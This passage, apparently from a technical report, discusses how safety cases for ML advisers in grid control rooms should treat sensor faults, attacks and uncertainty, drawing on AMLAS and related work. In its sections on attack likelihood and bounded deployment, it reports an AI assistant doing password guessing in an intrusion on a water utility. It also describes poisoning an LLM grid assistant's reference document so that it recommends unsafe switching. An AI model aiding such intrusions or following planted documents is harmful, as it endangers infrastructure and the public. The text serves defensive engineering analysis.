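| Article 15(5) (cybersecurity) | no | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (planned) | through distribution shift | yes | unclear | through distribution shift |

### When nobody knows the cause

The duties on faults and attacks are worth keeping separate because, under a single duty of robustness, a provider might test only random faults, which are easy to run and give good-looking results. The grid agent tested by Tjhay and colleagues withstood most such faults but collapsed under the learned disturber. An explicit duty to consider attacks makes attack tests harder to omit. Faults and attacks also need different defences, since replacing old sensors does not stop an intruder.

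The separation causes relatively little trouble during design. Both duties apply to the same provider from the start, so the provider cannot avoid them by claiming not to know why a future reading might be wrong. But large organisations often give the two duties to different teams. A slow change in a tank's level sensor could then go untested, because the safety team leaves falsification to the security team, which looks for sudden intrusions.

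Another gap is the combination of faults and attacks, which separate safety and security tests can miss. Suppose a pump controller works safely if the reported tank level is wrong by at most 15 mm. The safety team shows that the controller tolerates a sensor drift of 10 mm, and the security team shows the same for a falsification of 10 mm. Both results are correct, but if an attacker falsifies the reading of a sensor that has already drifted in the same direction, the error is 20 mm and the controller fails.

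Not knowing why a reading was wrong also creates a legal problem after an accident, because the legal question depends on the cause. The authority has to ask whether the system was as resilient as possible if a fault caused the error, or whether the security measures were appropriate to the risk if somebody falsified the reading. When investigators cannot tell which happened, the provider has an incentive to favour the explanation that is easier to defend. A provider with a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act might prefer to blame an attacker, while one with weak security might prefer to blame an old sensor.

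Adding a requirement that does not depend on the cause of a wrong reading seems better than treating every wrong reading as a possible attack. The latter would avoid this argument, but it would be expensive, and the operator would spend much of its time investigating worn-out equipment. For the pump, the new requirement would have the provider state the largest total error that the controller tolerates and how many sensors may be wrong at once, then test up to those limits. Article 15 already permits the redundancy this would encourage, such as taking the median of three gauges.

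The provider would still need separate evidence of how often sensors drift and how easily an intruder could reach them. The tests would also have to search for the worst combination of errors within the limits, not only try random combinations.

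## How a safety case can treat each stressor

A provider that has tested a system up to stated limits still has to explain why those tests show it is safe enough to use. Many industries do this in a safety case, a written argument that splits a broad claim, such as "this controller will not cause a blackout", into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as covering "a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one control room does not automatically cover another with different sensors.

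### From a hazard to a test

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds a safety case for the ML component of a larger system in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work down to what the model must do. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must locate the pedestrians there correctly. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. People sufficiently independent of the developers then verify the model on data the developers have not seen.

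The AMLAS process is thorough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

AMLAS requires at least one test or proof for every safety requirement, and the result must be meaningful in the operating environment. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by 0.06 or more. Such a proof is little evidence of how well the network works in rain. For a power grid, engineers would have to translate the certified radius (the size of input change the proof covers) into how many meters can be wrong and by how many megawatts.

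AMLAS covers only the ML component and takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety process for the whole system. It also concentrates on models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Many grid agents learn by trial and error instead, and Hawkins and colleagues expect AMLAS to help with these mainly through its guidance on requirements and data.

### Uncertainty about the argument itself

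A complete set of documents can still contain a bad argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes uncertainty in the environment, the observations and the technical system. The environment may be too complex to describe fully, sensors are imperfect, training data are incomplete or wrongly labelled, and the model may have learned the wrong relation. These all contribute to what the paper calls assurance uncertainty, meaning that the evidence may be too thin or irrelevant to the claim, and the claim itself may be wrong or out of date.

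These categories describe where uncertainty arises, so a single category can include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty in the environment, for example, includes the randomness of household demand (aleatoric) and storms that nobody has recorded (epistemic).

Burton and Herd count a system as acceptably safe if

(Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds and the output is safe) / (Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ target

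Here P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in use, and A is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions, such as that no more than three meters are missing. Nobody knows P exactly, so engineers count failures in a test set instead.

Suppose a test set has 900 calm cases and 100 storm cases, and the model fails in ten of the storm cases and none of the calm ones. The measured failure rate is 1%. If storms make up 2% of actual use, the true rate is 0.2%, but if they make up 30%, it is 3%. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore argues that such tests are usually not enough. Engineers also need evidence about the model's specific weaknesses and about how well the surrounding checks stop its errors from causing harm.

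Burton and Herd's own argument rests on five claims:

| Claim | Uncertainty it addresses | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements are complete | Environment and task | Standard descriptions of conditions; known causes of errors |
| The data are suitable | Observations | Coverage of conditions; checks on labels |
| The design can meet the requirements | Technical system | Choice of model; redundancy and plausibility checks |
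| The model performs well enough | Technical system | Tests and formal proofs |
| Staff and software deal with problems that emerge in use | Environment, and the argument itself | Monitoring, restrictions on use, controlled updates |

They then ask of every step in the argument whether its assumptions hold, whether its evidence is sound, and whether that evidence supports the claim. A detector for unfamiliar inputs has trouble with all three. Engineers can define "unfamiliar" only if they can describe everything familiar, and a gap in that description causes false alarms, as when the safe.trAIn monitor flagged the signal box. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so most tests have to use artificial ones. Even a detector that works may barely reduce the failure rate if most dangerous errors happen on familiar inputs.

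Burton and Herd grade the remaining doubt on a four-level scale: randomness in the world, statistical confidence in a measurement, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of how the situation works. More test cases help only with the second level, because they narrow a confidence interval even if the tests cover the wrong conditions.

Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing case may be possible if engineers understand either the model's behaviour or both the environment and the task. If they understand none of these well, no convincing case is conceivable with current methods. In that situation, the provider can restrict where the system operates and lift the restrictions gradually as experience accumulates. A grid adviser seems a better candidate for a convincing case than a car in city traffic, because the physics of power flow is well known even if the neural network is opaque.

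### Known risk and missing knowledge

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) builds on Varshney's earlier point that safety depends on epistemic uncertainty, and defines safety as minimising both risk, which is the expected harm, and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes.

The definition can change which system looks safer. Suppose adviser A fails once in 20,000 hours in tests that cover all the conditions it will meet. Adviser B fails once in 40,000 hours, but its tests cover the conditions in only 80% of its operating hours. The test results alone favour B, but B is worse overall if it fails more often than about once in 6,700 hours during the other 20%.

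The definition explains why a safety case needs other measures no matter how low the average error is. Varshney and Alemzadeh list four kinds from other branches of engineering: removing the hazard, adding reserves, failing safely, and procedures such as audits and training. The definition does not settle how much extra known risk is worth accepting in return for fewer unknowns.

### An adviser in a grid control room

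Suppose a grid company wants to use an ML adviser that reads power flows and forecasts and suggests an action every five minutes. An operator decides whether to carry it out. A suggestion counts as dangerous if it passes the automatic checks but would overload a line so badly that the line disconnects before the operator can correct the mistake. The company requires fewer than one dangerous suggestion per 10,000 hours (about 14 months) of continuous use. That rate would be far too high if the adviser acted alone.

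The safety case makes a separate claim for each stressor, with a runtime monitor and a planned response:

| Stressor | Claim | Runtime monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural perturbation | Sensor noise and faults cause fewer than one dangerous suggestion in 10,000 hours | Residual test; count of missing readings | Estimate the missing values; suspend advice if there are too many |
| Adversarial perturbation | An attacker who controls up to five ordinary meters cannot cause a dangerous suggestion | Comparison with separately secured meters | Disconnect the adviser; work from the secured meters; investigate |
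| Aleatoric uncertainty | Flow exceeds its predicted upper limit after at most 1% of suggestions | Running count of exceedances | Widen the margin |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The adviser makes suggestions only in conditions that its training and tests cover | Checks on weather, demand and grid layout that do not use the model | Abstain; hand over to the operator; record the case |

### 30,000 hours without a failure

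For natural perturbations, the company can run the adviser with realistic noise and faults and count dangerous suggestions. If these occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For a rate of one in 10,000 hours, this probability falls to 5% when

t = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 hours

If the company sees no failure in 30,000 hours, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 hours. With one failure, it would need about 47,400 hours to make the same claim. A single adviser takes 3.4 years to complete 30,000 hours, but 100 simulated copies take less than two weeks.

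The claim holds only if use resembles the test. If storms make up 1% of the test, the adviser has spent 300 hours in them, and the same calculation can support only a claim of one failure per 100 hours in storms. The hours also have to be independent. Thirty short storms provide better evidence than one storm that lasts 300 hours, because a single storm repeatedly exposes the adviser to much the same situation. A simulation has to include faults that affect many sensors together, such as a shared calibration drift. Retraining changes the adviser, so the old hours no longer count directly towards the claim.

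This method is impractical for much stricter targets. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours would take three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years for one adviser. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing of software but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

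The company could reach the stricter target by adding a check that misses at most one in 100 of the adviser's dangerous suggestions. This works only if the check does not tend to fail in the same cases as the adviser, as it might if both used the same faulty readings.

It remains unproven that the simulated faults resemble those of the next ten years, particularly where several occur together.

### An attacker who chooses the inputs

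In 30,000 hours of testing, the adviser processes 360,000 sets of readings. Suppose one set in a billion would lead to a dangerous suggestion. The test then has a 99.96% chance of including no such set, and without an attacker the company could expect about one failure every 83 million hours. An attacker who finds one of these sets and can feed it to the adviser needs only one attempt. The failure rate under attack depends on how often an attacker gets in, so the failure-free hours put no limit on it.

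The evidence for this claim has to come from other sources. A threat model specifies which meters the attacker can reach and whether he has a copy of the adviser. Securing enough meters to determine the grid's state limits the effect of false readings from the others. In adaptive tests, people who know both the adviser and its monitor try to defeat both at once, and change their approach after each failed attempt.

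Such a test records how hard the testers searched. If four testers who control five meters find nothing dangerous in a month, that does not give a probability that no dangerous attack exists. There are nearly 5.5 million ways to choose five of 60 ordinary meters, and each meter can report many values. A formal proof could cover all of them, but probably only for a simple check on the adviser's suggestions and not for the neural network itself.

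The response also has to be fast enough. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the time from the start of an incident to its containment, rather than only the detector's speed. Suppose operators have 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line. Detection takes two minutes, confirming the alarm six, getting approval five and switching three, so they finish one minute too late. A detector that works twice as fast would save one minute, just enough to meet the limit, whereas letting the operator on duty act without approval would save five.

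The claim does not cover an attacker who controls more than five meters, an insider, or a supplier that delivers a manipulated model. Thapa and colleagues point out that digital signatures and lists of components can establish where a model came from, but not that it behaves safely. Someone may later invent a better attack, so the company should repeat the adaptive tests even if neither the adviser nor the grid has changed.

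### Margins and unfamiliar conditions

Random changes in demand can overload a line even if every reading is correct. Suppose the adviser predicts that a suggested action will leave 85 MW on a line with a limit of 100 MW, and its prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 MW. The flow should exceed 85 + 2.33 × 5 = 96.7 MW only 1% of the time, and this is below the line's limit, so the suggestion can go ahead.

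The company tests such margins by comparing the predictions with what happened. In 10,000 independent cases, about 100 flows should exceed their upper limits, and anything from 80 to 120 is consistent with good calibration. The company also has to count misses separately for calm and heavily loaded hours, since the total can look right even when one group has frequent misses. Even then, the counts do not prove how large the rarest errors can be.

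A calibrated margin does not protect against attack. If an attacker falsifies the readings so that a true forecast of 100 MW appears as 85 MW, the stated upper limit is still 96.7 MW, but the flow will exceed the line's real limit about half the time.

For epistemic uncertainty, the evidence is a record of which conditions the training and test data cover. Suppose engineers describe conditions by six factors, such as temperature, wind and the number of lines out of service, with three levels each. This gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Many of these may have no data, but there are only 135 pairs of levels from two different factors, so engineers could require a minimum number of test cases for every pair. Under AMLAS, the evidence should likewise cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately.

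The adviser should abstain outside these conditions, however confident it is. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that classifiers usually report low confidence near the boundary between two answers, which makes sense where many examples show how the answers overlap. Where there are no examples, the position of the boundary is a guess, so high confidence far from it means little. They recommend that a human always examine rare combinations of inputs. This suits an adviser whose operator has several minutes to decide, but a system that acts within milliseconds needs an automatic safe state.

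Engineers can use the recorded abstentions to extend the training data. Burton and Herd add that any such update must not make other safety properties unacceptably worse, so the company has to repeat earlier tests as well as run new ones.

The main gap is a factor that nobody thought to put on the list. A list that included temperature but not how fast it changes would have missed the sudden cold that surprised PJM in December 2022. Abstentions would also cluster in storms, when operators are busiest, and could overload them, as the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

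More evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. If the company doubles its failure-free test to 60,000 hours, the failure rate the test supports falls to one failure in 20,000 hours in the tested conditions, but the company learns nothing about a sixth compromised meter or a storm unlike any in the test.

### How likely an attack is

A company might ask whether it needs the claim about attackers. The safe.trAIn team excluded adversarial examples because it judged them unlikely, and recent incidents partly support that view.

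Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises about 40 attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky recorded for the second quarter of 2026. Most used familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Attackers needed knowledge of the machinery to damage it. One intruder destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and its function for raising chlorine levels was unfinished.

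AI may reduce this need for expertise. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026. Dragos found that the attacker had used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified a server as a gateway to the utility's control systems and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

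Dragos concludes from one failed attempt that current AI models make industrial systems easier for intruders to find but do not give attackers new capabilities against them. That was a fair conclusion from the incident, but newer models may already be more capable. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found the strongest evidence for AI that assists human attackers, rather than AI that compromises infrastructure on its own.

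The Monterrey attacker used AI but did not attack an AI model. None of these accounts describes anyone crafting inputs to mislead an ML model in an operating infrastructure system, and no such attack appears to be publicly documented. Mahendran and colleagues found no attack on AI weather forecasts outside theoretical studies.

The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. Few control rooms have used machine learning models for long, so there have been few targets. Operators could also mistake a successful attack for a sensor fault or an ordinary model error and never discover it.

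Attackers have already falsified the kind of data such a model would use. Help Net Security reports that a group believed to have links to Iran has attacked industrial controllers in US water and energy systems since at least March 2026, and that the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. An adviser that used the same data would have received false inputs even if the attackers did not know about it. So the company could reasonably put less effort into testing tiny, calculated changes to the data, but it should test crude falsification of several readings.

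### One worst-case requirement, or two separate arguments

Some engineers might prefer a single requirement for all disturbances, that the adviser must stay safe for any error in the readings up to a stated size. This requires no probabilities or judgement about causes, and a proof would remain valid if a fault turned out to be an attack. It can work well when there are only a few sensors, as in the earlier proof for a relief valve with two gauges.

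The margin needed to cover worst-case sensor errors grows with the number of sensors. Suppose the predicted flow on a line depends on 100 meters, each with a weight of 0.1 and an error of up to 5 MW. The prediction can then be wrong by up to 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50 MW. On a line with a limit of 100 MW, a margin that large would leave half the capacity unused. If the actual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 MW, they typically shift the prediction by only about 2 MW. The margin also doesn't cover random variation in demand or errors the model makes when all its inputs are correct.

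Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, argue that relying too much on fixed robustness certificates can make a system more fragile, because developers assume safety that the certificates do not provide. They recommend continual stress tests, in simulation or on a small scale, so that the system improves with each new difficulty. They still want certificates as a safety net against known disturbances. A grid company can follow this advice in a simulator, but every improvement changes the adviser and makes some earlier evidence outdated.

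One could instead separate safety and security completely, with a document and a team for each, and there are good reasons to do so. The two need different experts. Their evidence also goes out of date at different rates, since a new attack can appear suddenly while a meter's noise may stay the same for years. Finally, a company may want to show its safety case to many people but keep the weaknesses in its defences secret.

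However, completely separate arguments would not cover combinations, such as a falsified reading from a sensor that has already drifted. Thapa and colleagues therefore call for evidence of safety under interacting attacks and operational stress, rather than under one disturbance at a time. The company can keep separate arguments if both teams share one limit on the total error and test up to it together. With a limit of 15 MW, for example, they might allow 5 MW for noise and drift and 10 MW for falsification.

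### Relying on the uncertainty estimate

A good uncertainty estimate could make much of this work unnecessary. If it reliably flagged the adviser's doubtful cases, nobody would need to list all the conditions in advance or find the cause of each error. For example, if one suggestion in 1,000 were dangerous and the estimate flagged 95% of these, only one suggestion in 20,000 would be dangerous and unflagged.

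But the estimate may miss the errors that matter most. Suppose half of the dangerous suggestions occur in unfamiliar conditions, where the models in an ensemble make the same mistake and the estimate catches only 20%. Then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80% = 42.5% of dangerous suggestions get through, or about one in 2,400 of all suggestions. An attacker who targets the estimate could make this worse. The safety case can therefore use the estimate only as an additional reason to abstain.

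### Limiting what the adviser can do

The most attractive alternative is to limit the adviser's authority so that no output can do much harm. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment: narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to reverse every action. In their example, an attacker alters a reference document used by a grid assistant based on a language model, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. An operator under time pressure might accept it, and other software might reuse the false information. Limiting the assistant's actions would help in this case, even though filtering out false meter readings would not.

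Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match the degree of autonomy to the task:

| Human role | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|
| None during operation, within fixed safety limits | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Supervises and can override | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Must approve each action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Sets goals and limits | Crises and unexpected events |

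This scheme would require an operator to approve every switching action the adviser suggests. It is supported by argument rather than experiment, and Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information also impair human judgement in a crisis.

A limit on actions can give a guarantee that does not depend on the cause of an error. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW, and the company allows at most one action every 15 minutes, each adding no more than 10 MW to any line. Two bad actions can bring the line to its limit but not over it, and a third cannot come until 30 minutes after the first. Operators therefore have at least 30 minutes to notice the error before the adviser can overload the line, whether the cause is a broken sensor, an attacker or an unfamiliar storm.

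The guarantee depends on knowing the true flow. If the line already carries 95 MW and a false reading shows 80 MW, one bad action can overload it. The software that enforces the limit therefore needs secured measurements and a correct model of the grid. Human approval has the same weakness if the operator sees the same false reading.

Limits on the adviser's authority also cannot prevent harm from missing advice. Sharma and Pursiainen warn of errors of omission, in which a system fails to act when it should. If operators rely on the adviser and it gives no warning while a line heats up, limiting its authority does not protect the line. Tight limits can also cause omissions, since an adviser that may shift only 10 MW at a time cannot suggest the 30 MW change that a storm requires.

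Strict limits still seem best for a first deployment, because they reduce the harm from causes that nobody has thought of. The company could then relax the limits one at a time, providing new evidence for each claim that a change affects. Allowing larger actions in calm weather would mainly require more test hours and well-calibrated margins. Allowing any action without the operator's approval would also require new adaptive tests, since an attacker would no longer have to get past the operator.
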